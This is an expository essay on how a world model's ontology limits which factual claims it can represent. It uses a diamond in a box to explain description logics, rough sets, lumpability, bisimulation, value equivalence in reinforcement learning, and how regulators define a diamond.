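# Factual claims and the ontology of a world model

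## World models, ontologies and factual claims

A world model is a structure inside a mind or a machine that represents how things are and is used to predict what will happen. A person who expects to find the keys in the drawer has one, and so does a weather program that calculates how a grid of pressures and temperatures changes over time. The ontology of a world model is the set of objects, kinds, properties and relations the model uses to describe the world. The weather program's ontology consists of cells of air, their pressure and temperature, and the relation of adjacency between cells. A factual claim is a claim that is true or false depending on how the world is. "There is a diamond in that box" is a factual claim, but "Put the diamond back" is not, since nothing about the world could make it true or false.

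A world model's ontology limits which factual claims it can make, because a model can be right or wrong only about things it can describe. No values in the weather program's grid could amount to a claim about diamonds, however good its forecasts are.

### Three toy models of the box

Suppose a camera is pointed at a closed box on a table, and someone says there is a diamond inside. Three simple models might have to handle that claim.

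The pixel model predicts only camera images. Its ontology consists of pixel positions, moments and brightness values. A state is one complete way things could be, as far as the description goes, so here it is a full sequence of images. The model can directly represent the fact that the pixel in row 40, column 12 will be brighter at noon than at eleven. It may even predict the flash of white when somebody lifts the lid. But if the lid is never lifted, the camera produces the same images whether the box holds a diamond, a lump of glass or nothing. The model then has a single state for all three cases, and it would take at least two to separate the case where the claim "the box holds a diamond" is true from those where it is false.

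The object model contains things, each of some kind, and relations between them. A kind is a category, such as diamond or box, that says what a thing is and often what counts as one of them. If the model records that b is a box, that s is a diamond and that s is in b, the claim follows directly. This is the ontology closest to ordinary English. It doesn't describe what things are made of, so it can't represent whether the diamond contains traces of nitrogen. And if its list of kinds doesn't include imitation stones, it has to record a piece of cut glass as a diamond or as something else already on the list.

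The atom model lists each atom's element, position and bonds. It can represent directly that atom 7,012 is a carbon atom bonded to four other carbon atoms, but it does not contain the terms "diamond" or "box". To work out from the model whether a diamond is in the box, someone has to define both terms, find carbon atoms that each bond to four others, find the atoms that make up the walls of the box, and check whether the carbon lies in the space the walls enclose. Given the definitions, the listed atoms determine the answer, although no line of the model expresses it.

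The carbon is the easy half of that search, which is why diamond became a stock example. Writers on AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend) wanted something that a designer could specify exactly to a machine, usually an imagined agent whose only goal is to make more of it. Diamond seems to have a precise definition, as carbon atoms each covalently bonded to four others. "Box" is harder to define, partly because a box can be made of cardboard, steel or ice.

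### Three uses of "ontology"

In philosophy, ontology is the study of what exists. Guizzardi, in *On Ontology, ontologies, Conceptualizations, Modeling Languages, and (Meta)Models*, traces the word to two seventeenth-century philosophers, Rudolf Göckel and Jacob Lorhard, and its popularity to a book that Christian Wolff published in 1730. Philosophers also call a particular system of categories, such as Aristotle's, *an* ontology. Guarino (1998), in *Formal Ontology and Information Systems*, points out that such a system does not depend on any language, so Aristotle's ontology is the same in Greek and in English. Most people who argue about whether Aristotle's ontology is correct treat this as a question about reality.

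Computer scientists borrowed the word "ontology" for something they build. Guizzardi traces its first appearance in their literature to a 1967 work on data modelling by Mealy, who separated the real world, the ideas of it in people's minds, and the symbols on paper or in storage. The definition that lasted is from *A Translation Approach to Portable Ontology Specifications* (Gruber, 1993), which called an ontology an "explicit specification of a conceptualization". A conceptualization consists of the objects, concepts and relations that somebody presumes to exist in an area of interest. Teams that had written separate programs wanted those programs to exchange statements, so they needed an agreed vocabulary, with a plain-language explanation of each term and formal axioms to constrain its use. For example, Gruber describes a relation "connects" between components, with an axiom that neither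 of two connected components may be part of the other. For a system of this sort, Gruber writes, what "exists" is exactly what it can represent. This is a rule for interpreting the system's vocabulary, and it does not help answer philosophical questions such as whether numbers exist.

Gruber's definition relies on the term "conceptualization", and Guarino and Giaretta (1995), in *Ontologies and Knowledge Bases*, found a flaw in the textbook account of it. The textbook described a table with five blocks in two piles and identified the conceptualization with the five blocks plus a list of which block was on which. If one block moves, the list changes, so by that account the conceptualization changes too, even though "on" still means the same thing. Guarino and Giaretta fixed this by defining a relation over all the possible arrangements of the blocks. In Guarino's later version, a conceptualization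 is a triple ⟨D, W, R⟩, where D is a set of objects, W is the set of possible states of affairs, and R is a set of conceptual relations. Each conceptual relation is a function that assigns to every state in W the objects (or pairs, or triples) that it holds for in that state.

We can use the same method to state the claim about the box exactly. Let *diamond* assign to each state w the set of things that are diamonds in w, let *in* assign to each state the pairs whose first member is inside the second, and let b be the box. Then the claim is true in w if and only if D contains some x such that x belongs to *diamond*(w) and the pair (x, b) belongs to *in*(w). A factual claim thus divides the states into those where it is true and those where it is false. Guarino concedes that the method treats "triangle" and "trilateral" as the same relation, since they pick out the same figures in every possible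 state, though many people would say that the two words differ in meaning. This limitation seems tolerable for a question about what is in a box.

In its remaining sense, "ontology" means the structure of an agent's own model, whether or not anyone has written it down. This use appeared early in the computing literature. Gruber held that every knowledge base commits to some conceptualization, explicitly or implicitly, and one of the seven readings of "ontology" that Guarino and Giaretta listed is the unspecified conceptual system that one may assume underlies a knowledge base. A toddler who sorts toys has an ontology in this sense, and so may a neural network trained on video. An observer has to infer such an ontology from the agent's behaviour or internal workings.

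A published specification is poor evidence about a program's inner structure. By Gruber's standard, a program commits to an ontology if its observable actions are logically consistent with the specification, regardless of how it stores its knowledge. Two programs could satisfy the same specification while one keeps a list of objects and the other a list of atoms.

### The ontology and the beliefs stated in it

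An ontology supplies the terms for saying that the diamond is in the box, and equally the terms for saying that it is not. Which of the two a model affirms is a further matter. Researchers in knowledge representation, the branch of AI that stores information as explicit sentences, built this division into description logics, a family of formal languages for the purpose. A knowledge base in such a language has a TBox (for "terminology"), which holds the general terms and axioms, and an ABox (for "assertions"), which holds statements about particular individuals. Baader, Horrocks and colleagues, in *An Introduction to Description Logic*, compare the TBox to the schema of a database and the ABox to the data that fill it. Their opening example, slightly reworded, describes a very small university:

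| TBox | ABox |
|---|---|
| Teacher: any person who teaches some course | CS600 is a course |
| Student: any person who attends some course | Mary is a person |
| No student teaches | Mary teaches CS600 |

For the object model of the box, the TBox might record that every diamond is a stone and that nothing is inside itself, while the ABox might record that s is a diamond and that s is in b. If a thief empties the box, the ABox entry that s is in b is out of date, but the TBox does not change. Guarino makes the same distinction, separating information that holds regardless of the state of affairs from information that depends on it.

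The two parts also differ in how easily they change. *Towards Closed World Reasoning in Dynamic Open Worlds (Extended Version)* (2010) proposes a way to revise such knowledge bases as the world changes. It lets only the ABox change and keeps the TBox fixed, on the ground that existing update methods do not suit concept definitions.

The two columns overlap, because some general axioms are also factual claims. "No student teaches" is one, and it is false at any university where doctoral students run seminars. If Mary, who teaches, enrols in a course and somebody records it, the knowledge base contradicts itself, and the logic does not determine whether to remove the new record or the old axiom. Baader and Nutt give a starker example in *Basic Description Logics*. The assertions that Mary is a mother and that Mary is a father are consistent if the TBox is empty, but they contradict each other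 if the TBox defines mothers as women, fathers as men, and a man as a person who is not a woman. A TBox therefore contains a vocabulary, which cannot be true or false, and generalizations, some of which can. Guarino allows for this by writing that an ontology describes facts that a community *assumes* to be always true because of what its members agreed the words mean. A mistaken assumption at that level does more damage than a wrong entry about one stone, because it rules out correct entries.

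### False, uncertain, unrepresentable, implicit

There are several different reasons why a model might not answer "yes" when asked whether there is a diamond in the box. The little university example shows them more clearly than the box example does.

The claim that Mary attends CS600 is false according to the knowledge base, although nobody entered a denial. The stored sentences entail that she does not attend, because Mary teaches, no student teaches, and any person who attends a course is a student. The claim that Mary teaches a second course is left open, because the stored sentences entail neither it nor its negation. Baader and Nutt stress that this is a choice about how to interpret missing information. An ordinary database has a "closed-world" reading, in which whatever is absent from the records counts as false, so it would return the answer that Mary teaches only one course. An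 ABox has an open-world reading, in which a claim is not counted as false just because it is absent. A probabilistic model can go further and assign the open claim a credence, which is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, such as 0.3.

The vocabulary has no terms for days or timetables, so it cannot express the claim that CS600 meets on Tuesdays. There is no sentence to assert, deny or give a credence of 0.3. To a user this can look just like uncertainty, since neither case yields an answer. But a complete register of who teaches and attends each course would settle whether Mary has a second course, while no amount of such data would settle whether CS600 meets on Tuesdays. Guarino makes a related point about the blocks. A description that records only how they are stacked fits many states of affairs, and the ontology must include locations to distinguish a pile at one end of the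 table from the same pile at the other.

A model cannot represent a claim if the claim's truth can differ between two states that the model treats as the same. A missing word alone does not make a claim unrepresentable. Baader and Nutt distinguish the base terms of a TBox from the names it defines using them. If the definitions are not circular, one can replace every defined name with its definition and lose nothing. If the university example lacked the name "Teacher", the claim that Mary is a teacher could still be expressed as the claim that she is a person who teaches some course. Likewise, the atom model can express claims about diamond without the word "diamond", if the definition by carbon bonds is correct.

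The remaining answers are those that a model implies but does not state. None of the six entries says that Mary is a teacher, but a few steps of inference show that she is. In Baader and Nutt's larger example, about a family, one can conclude that another Mary is a grandmother only by combining the definition of "grandmother" with entries about her, her son Peter and Peter's child. A mechanical procedure can make these inferences, but it may require a lot of computation. Writing out all the definitions in full can make a TBox exponentially larger, and some early description logics were so expressive that no procedure could decide in every case whether one concept falls under another. Gruber had warned of a similar gap between programs: a shared ontology guarantees that their statements are consistent with the agreed definitions, but not which questions any of them will answer.

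The problem is harder when the model has no documented vocabulary. Suppose we replace the toy pixel model with a large program, trained on years of video, that correctly predicts what the camera will show when the lid comes off. Something in the program's internal state must then vary with the contents of the box before any pixel does. The program may contain the equivalent of an atom model, in which case it already contains the answer about the diamond, but we still need a mapping from its internal states to claims in English. Or it may represent only that something in the box will glitter. As long as diamond and cut glass look alike on camera, the program's predictions will be equally good either way, so we can't tell from their accuracy whether the program implicitly contains the claim about the diamond or can't represent it.

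## How an ontology fixes the distinctions a model can draw

Suppose the box can hold a diamond, a cubic zirconia (a cheap synthetic substitute for diamond) or nothing, and that its lid is either open or closed. Three contents times two lid positions give six states. If we treat a proposition as the set of states where it is true, "there is a diamond in the box" is a set of two states, one with the lid open and one with it closed. Each of the six states is either in a given set or out of it, so there are 2^6 = 64 sets and 64 propositions, including one true in every state and one true in none.

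A model with poor instruments cannot use all 64. Say a lamp and a light sensor inside the box register whether anything sparkles, and a switch registers whether the lid is open. Both stones sparkle. The readings then sort the six states into four groups:

| Reading | States that produce it |
|---|---|
| Sparkle, lid open | diamond with lid open; zirconia with lid open |
| Sparkle, lid closed | diamond with lid closed; zirconia with lid closed |
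| No sparkle, lid open | empty with lid open |
| No sparkle, lid closed | empty with lid closed |

Mathematicians call such a division a partition and its groups cells. The model cannot tell apart the states within one cell.

### Which claims a partition can represent

A model can represent a claim exactly when the claim is a union of cells, meaning that within each cell the claim is either true in every state or false in every state. Listing the cells where the claim is true then defines it. Four cells have 2^4 = 16 unions, including "something sparkles" and "the lid is closed and nothing sparkles". "There is a diamond in the box" is not a union of cells, because it is true in one state of the cell "sparkle, lid open" and false in the other.

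Combining unions of cells with "and", "or" and "not" always produces another union of cells, so no combination of the 16 propositions yields a 17th.

Adding a second instrument can help, even one that can't detect diamonds on its own. Cubic zirconia is much denser than diamond, so someone could set a scale under the box to trip for a zirconia of a certain size but not for a diamond of the same size. A model with the lid switch and this scale, but no light sensor, merges the diamond with the empty box, so it can't represent the claim either. *Lowerbounds for Bisimulation by Partition Refinement* (2022) defines the common refinement of two partitions as all non-empty overlaps between a cell of one and a cell of the other. The common refinement of the sparkle partition and the scale partition separates all six states, because only a diamond sparkles without tripping the scale. Two models that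 can't express a claim separately can therefore sometimes express it by pooling their readings.

### The nearest claims from below and above

The sparkle model can at least get close to the claim about the diamond. In 1981 the Polish computer scientist Zdzisław Pawlak defined what "close" should mean here with his theory of rough sets. *The Evolution of Rough Sets 1970s–1981* (Marek, Orłowska and Düntsch, 2025) traces one source of the idea to relational databases. A row in such a database lists an object's properties, but several objects may have exactly those properties. No description in the database's terms can then pick out a set that contains some of these objects but not the others. Pawlak approximated such a set using two sets that the database can define, one inside it and one containing it.

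The definitions carry over directly from objects to states. Let X be the set of states where a claim is true, and let [w] be the cell that contains the state w. Following *On a Well-behaved Relational Generalisation of Rough Set Approximations* (2016), the lower approximation of X is {w : [w] ⊆ X}, which collects the cells that lie wholly inside X. The upper approximation is {w : [w] ∩ X ≠ ∅}, which collects every cell that overlaps X at all. If the two coincide, X is a union of cells and the model can represent the claim exactly. For the sparkle model they work out as follows:

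| Claim | Lower approximation | Upper approximation |
|---|---|---|
| The lid is open | The lid is open | The lid is open |
| The box holds a diamond | (true in no state) | Something sparkles |
| The box holds no diamond | Nothing sparkles | (true in every state) |
| The box holds no zirconia | Nothing sparkles | (true in every state) |
| The lid is open or the box holds a diamond | The lid is open | The lid is open or something sparkles |

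A dark reading rules out a diamond, but no reading could confirm one. The table also gives identical approximations for two different claims, "the box holds no diamond" and "the box holds no zirconia". The model can't distinguish them, even though exactly one is true whenever there is a stone in the box. Adding probabilities to the four cells would not fix this, because those probabilities don't determine how the chance of a sparkle is divided between the two stones.

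Combining the lower approximations of two claims may not give the lower approximation of the claim that at least one of them is true. "The box holds a diamond" and "the box holds a zirconia" both have an empty lower approximation, but "the box holds a diamond or a zirconia" is equivalent to the claim that something sparkles. So a model can be certain that one of two claims is true even though no reading could confirm either one.

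Marek and colleagues note that S5, a standard modal logic of "necessarily" and "possibly", suits rough sets. The lower approximation behaves like "necessarily", read as "the model's reading guarantees that", and the upper approximation behaves like "possibly", read as "the model's reading does not rule out that". In S5, whatever is necessary is necessarily necessary. This holds for rough sets because a lower approximation is already a union of cells, so taking its lower approximation again changes nothing.

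### How a vocabulary generates the cells

So far the cells have come from instruments, but when a model has a vocabulary, its terms generate the cells. Marek and colleagues recount that Pawlak's early descriptive systems built descriptions from attribute-value pairs, such as (lid, open), joined by logical connectives. A complete description picks one value for every attribute. Sparkle and lid have two values each, so there are four complete descriptions, one for each cell of the sparkle model. Replacing sparkle with a three-valued attribute, "contents", would give six.

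The number of complete descriptions grows quickly when the model covers several objects. Suppose a jeweller's model has names for five stones and two one-place predicates (terms that apply to one object at a time), "is a diamond" and "is scratched". A complete description settles whether each predicate applies to each stone. That makes ten yes-or-no questions, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 complete descriptions. In general, k one-place predicates and n named objects give 2^(kn) complete descriptions. Adding a predicate to the jeweller's model multiplies the total by 2^5 = 32, while adding a stone multiplies it by only 2^2 = 4. The number of propositions is 2 raised to the number of complete descriptions. For these five stones that is 2^1,024, which has 309 digits.

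These counts are upper limits, because axioms can rule descriptions out. If the jeweller's TBox includes the axiom that no diamond is scratched, each stone has three possible descriptions instead of four, and only 3^5 = 243 of the 1,024 remain. Adding a two-place predicate such as "is heavier than" raises the upper limit from 1,024 to 2^35, or about 34 billion, because it adds as many as 25 questions, one for each ordered pair of stones.

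### Why symmetry hides differences

The model also needs names to distinguish all 1,024 descriptions. Suppose the jeweller's model has no names, only the two predicates and general words such as "some", "every", "not" and "the same as". It can still represent that exactly two of the stones are scratched diamonds, but not which two. Each stone fits one of four types (diamond or not, scratched or not), and the model can represent only how many stones fit each type. Five stones can be distributed over four types in 56 ways, so the model groups the 1,024 descriptions into 56 cells.

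A general result in logic limits which situations a vocabulary can distinguish. Suppose the objects in situation A can be paired one to one with the objects in situation B, so that every term in the vocabulary applies to objects in A exactly when it applies to their partners in B. If the vocabulary contains names, the object each name refers to in A must also be paired with the object it refers to in B. When such a pairing exists, no sentence in the vocabulary can be true in A and false in B.

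The proof starts from the simplest sentences, since every other sentence is built from them with "not", "and", "or", "some" and "every". The simplest sentences have the same truth value in A and B by the definition of the pairing. If two sentences each have the same truth value in A and B, so do their negations and their combinations with "and" or "or". "Some" and "every" cannot introduce a difference, because any object in A that meets a condition has a partner in B that meets it, and vice versa. When the situations and the vocabulary are finite, the converse also holds. If no such pairing exists, some sentence is true in one situation and false in the other, though it may have to be a very long one that lists every object in A and describes each as fully as the vocabulary allows.

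Two identical boxes stand side by side, and one of them contains a diamond. If a model's vocabulary contains only "box", "diamond" and "in", the model cannot distinguish a diamond in the left box from a diamond in the right box. Swapping the boxes turns one situation into the other, and none of these terms depends on which box is which. To express the difference, someone has to add a term that does, such as a name for one of the boxes or the relation "to the left of".

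Adding detail to a model does not help it distinguish two things if the detail is the same for both. Spearmint oil and caraway oil contain different forms of carvone, which are mirror images of each other and smell different. A version of the atom model that lists only elements and bonds describes both forms identically, since they have the same atoms and bonds. Adding every distance between atoms would not separate them, because a mirror image preserves distances. The model needs a term for handedness, or for something that determines it.

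### When a coarse model can still predict

So far there is no reason for the sparkle model to have more than four cells. But a world model also predicts, and some partitions make good prediction impossible.

Mathematicians often describe uncertain change with a Markov chain, a system in which the probability of each next state depends on the current state and not on how the system got there. Write p(s, C′) for the total probability of moving from state s to any of the states in cell C′. The chain is lumpable with respect to a partition if, for every pair of cells C and C′ and any two states s₁ and s₂ in C,

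p(s₁, C′) = p(s₂, C′).

The chance of moving to each other cell must be the same from every state in the present cell. *A Lumpability-Driven Taxonomy of Strong and Weak Stochastic Bisimilarities* (Romanello, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) sets out the continuous-time version of this condition, which uses transition rates instead of probabilities per step. It also reports the theorem that the sequence of cells is itself a Markov chain for all initial probabilities if and only if the condition holds.

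The sparkle partition passes at room temperature. Suppose that each hour somebody moves the lid with probability 0.2, whatever is in the box. The probability of reaching the cell "sparkle, lid closed" is then 0.2 from both "diamond with lid open" and "zirconia with lid open". The same holds when the lid starts closed, and each empty state has a cell to itself. The four-cell model therefore predicts its own readings as well as a six-state model could, and nobody could tell from any number of readings that it merges two kinds of stone.

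If the box were ceramic and heated to 800 °C in air, a diamond inside would burn, because diamond is carbon. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, gives the usual range for its combustion temperature in air as 870 to 1,070 K, or roughly 600 to 800 °C. *Oxidation Effects on Polycrystalline Diamond Film Surface* reports that thin diamond films, tested at 500 to 800 °C, began to oxidize at about 700 °C. A cut gem has much less surface for its mass than a film, so it would take longer to burn away. According to Live Science's *Can diamonds burn?*, a diamond burning in ordinary air only glows, and a flame usually requires pure oxygen. Cubic zirconia is already an oxide, so it would not burn, and it melts only above 2,500 °C.

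Suppose a diamond under an open lid burns away within the hour with probability 0.3 (an invented number, but any number above zero would do). The lid still moves with probability 0.2. The probability of reaching "no sparkle, lid open" is now 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 from "diamond with lid open" and 0 from "zirconia with lid open". Both starting states are in the same cell, so the partition is no longer lumpable.

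The failure affects the model's predictions of the readings. Suppose half the sparkling stones are diamonds and the lid happens to stay open. In the first hour the sparkle vanishes with probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. About five diamonds in six would have burned within five hours, so a stone still sparkling then has about a 0.14 chance of being a diamond, and its sparkle has about a 0.04 chance of vanishing in the next hour. The reading is the same at the start of hour one and the start of hour six, but the right forecast is different. A model with four cells and no memory has to use the same probability for both hours. More data would fix a badly estimated probability, but it won't let this model distinguish the two cases.

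Such a model could improve by tracking how long the stone has been in the heat, or by introducing a latent variable, which is something a model posits to explain its readings but does not observe. Here the variable would divide sparkling stones into those that burn and those that don't. The category of stones that burn would not quite match the concept of diamond, because it would also include a glittering chip of acrylic until some further difference, such as how fast each burns, separated the two. The four-cell model's failure appears only if the relevant cases turn up. In a shop that stocks only zirconia, the model would forecast perfectly in the furnace too, even though lumpability fails, because lumpability requires success from every initial distribution and this shop supplies only one.

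### Finding the distinctions that prediction requires

Anyone who has the full six-state chain can find the missing distinctions mechanically. The procedure starts with the partition whose cells are the outcomes to predict. If two states in a cell have different probabilities of reaching some other cell, the cell is split to separate those states. This is repeated until no cell needs splitting.

For the heated box, the procedure starts with the four sparkle cells. It splits "sparkle, lid open" because only the diamond burns. It then splits "sparkle, lid closed" too, even if a tight lid keeps out the air and nothing burns under it, because opening the lid would move the diamond and the zirconia into different cells. All six states end up separate. The model needs to distinguish the stones even while they behave identically, because somebody may open the lid later.

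A closely related result appears in the theory of computing. Robin Milner introduced bisimulation to describe systems that can match each other step by step. Two states are bisimilar if, whatever step either one can take, the other can take a step of the same type, and the resulting states are also bisimilar. For systems with labelled steps, *Lowerbounds for Bisimulation by Partition Refinement* notes that repeated splitting produces the coarsest stable partition that refines the initial one, and that the cells of this partition are exactly the classes of bisimilar states. *Symblicit algorithms for optimal strategy synthesis in monotonic Markov decision processes* (2014) uses the same kind of splitting on Markov chains, where the largest bisimulation gives the smallest chain that preserves the original's behaviour.

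Labels can represent actions. If "heat" is one of the available actions, diamond and zirconia are not bisimilar, even if nobody in the workshop has ever lit the furnace, because the definition covers possible steps as well as actual ones. If the only available action is moving the lid, they are bisimilar.

The choice of initial partition matters a great deal. Romanello and colleagues point out that two partitions always satisfy the ordinary lumpability condition. One gives every state its own cell, and the other puts all the states into a single cell. A one-cell model of the box predicts only that the box will be in some state, which is always correct but useless. Accurate predictions are therefore evidence of good distinctions only if they concern something a coarser model would get wrong.

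### Why the finest partition is not always best

The partition with one state per cell always passes the test, but it has too many states to be practical for anything much larger than a box. Thirty yes-or-no features give 2^30 states, slightly over a billion, and a full table of transition probabilities between them has about 10^18 entries. Romanello and colleagues describe lumping as a technique for getting exact results about a large chain from a smaller one. The skill lies in merging as many states as possible while keeping the results exact.

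What a model must be exact about, though, depends on its purpose. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) takes this idea further than lumpability does. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards how to act. In the model-based kind, it learns a model of its environment and plans with it. Researchers usually train the model to predict the next state as accurately as possible and think about planning afterwards. The paper argues that a program with limited capacity should learn only what its planning will use.

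They state the requirement in terms of the Bellman operator, a basic step in calculating how good a situation is. Let v assign a number to each state, and let the policy π be a rule for choosing actions. The operator gives

T_π[v](s) = E[r(s, A) + γ v(S′)].

Here A is the action that π selects in state s, r is the expected reward for that action, S′ is the next state, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over the possible actions and next states. Two models are value equivalent with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions v if they give the same result for every policy and function in those sets.

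Suppose an agent is rewarded only for displaying something that sparkles, its only choices are to move the lid or leave it alone, and nobody heats anything. Every function v the agent uses then gives a diamond and a zirconia the same number when the lid is in the same position. A model that merges the two stones is therefore value equivalent to the truth. So is a model in which every zirconia turns into a diamond overnight, since either stone will be worth the same to this agent tomorrow. Value equivalence can thus permit false beliefs about the stones as well as missing ones, and neither would make the agent's planning worse.

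The paper bounds how much this leaves open. Six states and two actions make twelve state-action pairs. Each pair has six next-state probabilities that must sum to one, so specifying a model means choosing 12 × 5 = 60 numbers. If |S| is the number of states, |A| the number of actions, m the number of linearly independent policies (strictly, independent state by state) and k the number of linearly independent functions, then at most |S|(|S||A| − mk) of those numbers remain free. At most four functions that value the two stones alike can be linearly independent, one for each cell of the sparkle partition. With two policies, that leaves up to 6 × (12 − 8) = 24 numbers free, all of which concern how the probability of a sparkle divides between diamond and zirconia. With the same two policies and six independent functions, the bound falls to zero, leaving only the true probabilities.

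Grimm and colleagues also tested the approach in simple tasks, such as catching a falling object or finding a way through four rooms. They collected data by acting at random, trained some models to predict transitions and others for value equivalence, and tried the policy derived from each model in the real task. The value-equivalent models generally led to better policies, most clearly when the models had little capacity. The researchers conjecture that the same principle explains the success of several larger programs, including DeepMind's game-playing MuZero. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) likewise faults classical model learning because it may model aspects of the environment that are irrelevant to the task.

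More varied experience can give an agent a reason to draw missing distinctions, as when a buyer pays more for diamonds than for zirconias or a furnace affects them differently. Grimm and colleagues prove that as the policies and functions multiply, the class of value-equivalent models shrinks until only the true model is left, provided the learner can represent it. But the guarantee requires as many independent functions as there are states, which is six for the box and over a billion for thirty yes-or-no features. An agent that groups states into clusters when it estimates value has far fewer, and Grimm and colleagues observe that it cannot distinguish two models with the same transition probabilities between clusters. If diamond and zirconia share a cluster, the agent can score perfectly whatever it believes about which of them is in the box, so finding out what a particular network represents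 takes a separate experiment.

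## What the claim about the diamond requires of a model

Logicians write "there is a diamond in that box" as

for some x, Diamond(x) and In(x, b),

where b is a name for the box. The claim concerns the present, so a fuller version adds a time t, the moment of speaking:

for some x, Diamond(x, t) and In(x, b, t).

To represent the claim, a model needs something that corresponds to each symbol: objects for x to range over, a test for being a diamond, a relation of containment, a way to pick out one particular box, and a way to track things over time. These requirements are easy to overlook in ordinary cases, because a loose diamond in a closed box counts as a diamond in the box under any test someone might propose.

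### One object or many

Suppose there are two stones, a diamond and a piece of glass, one in the box and the other beside it on the table. A model with only a diamond detector for the whole room and a sensor for whether the box is occupied gets the same readings whichever stone is in the box. It can represent "some x is a diamond" and "some x is in the box", but not that the same x is both. To represent the claim that a diamond is in the box, a model has to attach both descriptions to one object.

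A model also has to tell one object from several. If someone grinds a one-carat diamond, which weighs 0.2 grams, into cubes ten micrometres across and leaves the dust in the box, each of the roughly 57 million grains is still carbon with the crystal structure of diamond, so each makes the formula true. The owner would say that the diamond is gone, even though all the material is still there. English uses "diamond" both as a mass term, like "water", for a kind of stuff, and as a count term, like "pebble", for separate things. To agree with the owner, a model must add a condition on size or shape to its test for Diamond(x).

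Counting diamonds requires more. "There are two diamonds in the box" means that for some x and some y, both are diamonds, both are in the box, and x ≠ y. Suppose x and y are groups of atoms in the atom model. A one-carat stone contains about 10^22 atoms, and the group formed by leaving out just one of them still passes any reasonable test for diamond, so a box with one such stone would contain at least 10^22 diamonds. The usual fix is to count a group only if no larger group that includes it also passes. This gives the right count for separate stones. For two crystals that have grown together, the count depends on whether the rule lets a group extend across the join, and a list of atoms doesn't determine which rule to use.

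The original claim avoids this problem because a "for some x" claim is true whether one x satisfies it or 10^22 do. A model can therefore be reliable about whether the box holds a diamond even if it is very unreliable about how many the box holds.

### In that box, now

If a ring with a diamond in it is in the box, the diamond is in the box too. A model that lists only the ring isn't enough to support this inference. It also needs an entry for the diamond, a relation of parthood, and an axiom that if x is part of y and y is in z, then x is in z. The reverse axiom, that if x is part of y and x is in z, then y is in z, would be wrong, because a person can put a finger in the box without being in the box.

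People say that an open box has a diamond in it even though the box doesn't fully enclose any space, so defining containment as "inside the space that the walls enclose" seems good enough only for a closed box. A stone glued into a hole in the wall causes a different problem, because it is part of the box and few people would list it among the contents.

The name b has to pick out the right box. Suppose two identical boxes stand side by side, a speaker points at the left one, and someone swaps them while the camera is off. If b is short for "the box on the left", it now refers to the other box. That reading also requires the model to count boxes, since the description works only if exactly one box is on the left, and a smaller box inside that one would make it fail. If b instead refers to the box the speaker pointed at, the model has to track that box through the swap. It could lose track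 without any of its records contradicting each other.

The time t matters because objects change. A diamond can lose its scratches and still exist, so a model can handle polishing by changing one entry. When a diamond burns to carbon dioxide, no object remains that used to be a diamond, so the model has to drop the object. This is one reason to treat "diamond" as a kind and "scratched" as a property.

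Nothing in the formula connects the stone at t with any stone at an earlier time. "The diamond is *still* in the box" does make that connection, and it is much harder to judge. Suppose a machine takes the stone apart at noon, keeps the loose atoms in the box, and puts every atom back in its place at one o'clock. There is no diamond in the box at half past twelve, but there is one at two o'clock. Whether it is the original stone depends on whether sameness requires unbroken existence or only the same atoms in the same arrangement. If the machine instead rebuilds the stone from new carbon and reassembles the old atoms in another room, then by the same-atoms standard the original diamond has left the box. In both versions, "There is a diamond in that box" is true at two o'clock, whichever standard a model uses.

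Writers on AI alignment have also discussed the reassembled diamond as a test for systems that answer questions about a diamond's safety. One suggestion is to let the system answer "ambiguous" and have it choose plans that keep the diamond plainly intact. That seems sensible for a jeweller's vault, where such plans are easy to find.

### What makes a stone a diamond

The test for Diamond(x) looks like a matter for chemists. Regulators have had to write one down, though, and their definitions disagree.

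The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, publishes guides for the jewellery trade. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) gives the older definition of a diamond, "a natural mineral consisting essentially of pure carbon crystallized in the isometric system". The isometric system is the class of crystals with cubic symmetry. The definition also includes a hardness of 10, a specific gravity of about 3.52 and a refractive index of 2.42. The FTC's *Guides for the Jewelry, Precious Metals, and Pewter Industries* (2018) removed the word "natural" and kept the rest. The commissioners approved the revised guides 5–0 (FTC, 2018).

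National Jeweler's *8 Key Changes the FTC Made to the Jewelry Guides* (2018) quotes the FTC's reasoning. When the FTC first used the definition in 1956, the only diamonds on the market came from mines. Laboratories have since learned to make stones with essentially the same optical, physical and chemical properties. "Thus, they are diamonds," the FTC concluded. Diamond Foundry, a company that grows diamonds, had argued that a diamond does not have to come out of the ground, and the FTC agreed.

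Researchers discovered that laboratory stones share these properties, but to call the stones diamonds, the FTC also had to decide that anything with these properties is a diamond, whatever its origin. Martin Rapaport, a prominent figure in the diamond trade, objected to that decision. Jeweller Magazine's *Diamond definition amended to include synthetics* quotes his complaint that the new definition concentrates on physical properties at the expense of scarcity and value. His criterion has some merit, because knowing a stone's origin helps predict what a buyer will pay, just as knowing its crystal structure helps predict how it will bend light or behave in a furnace.

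India, by contrast, now reserves the word "diamond", used alone, for natural stones, according to Hindustan Times' *India defines a 'diamond' amid lab-grown surge, US tariff woes*. Sellers must call the others "laboratory-grown" or "laboratory-created". Natural Diamond Council's *India's New Diamond Rule*, a press release from a body that promotes mined stones, welcomes the standard and describes it as a modified version of an international one from 2015. Elsewhere, the argument is about which adjective to use for laboratory-grown stones. JCK's *Russia Requires Lab-Growns Be Called "Synthetics"* reports that Russia has joined Belgium and France in requiring "synthetic". In September 2026 the board of CIBJO, the international jewellery confederation, recommended "synthetic" for international use, while accepting that national law takes precedence (CIBJO, 2026).

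Mineralogists also care about origin. The International Mineralogical Association, which approves the names of new minerals, counts something as a mineral only if geological processes formed it. It calls a factory-grown stone a synthetic equivalent of diamond, however closely the two match. The American text still begins "A diamond is a mineral". If "mineral" had its technical sense there, the definition would exclude laboratory stones even without "natural", so the revision admits them only if the FTC uses "mineral" more loosely than mineralogists do.

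Rules about when a seller may use the word "diamond" are easy to confuse with rules about what a diamond is. The FTC advises sellers not to use "diamond" alone for a stone with fewer than 17 polished facets, but it lets them call an uncut stone a "rough diamond". An uncut stone is therefore already a diamond, and polishing it only changes what a seller may call it. Sara Yood, who heads a trade body that advises jewellers on the law, told National Jeweler that the unqualified word still means a natural stone. On her reading, an American jeweller with a laboratory-grown diamond in the box could still mislead a customer by saying only "there's a diamond in the box".

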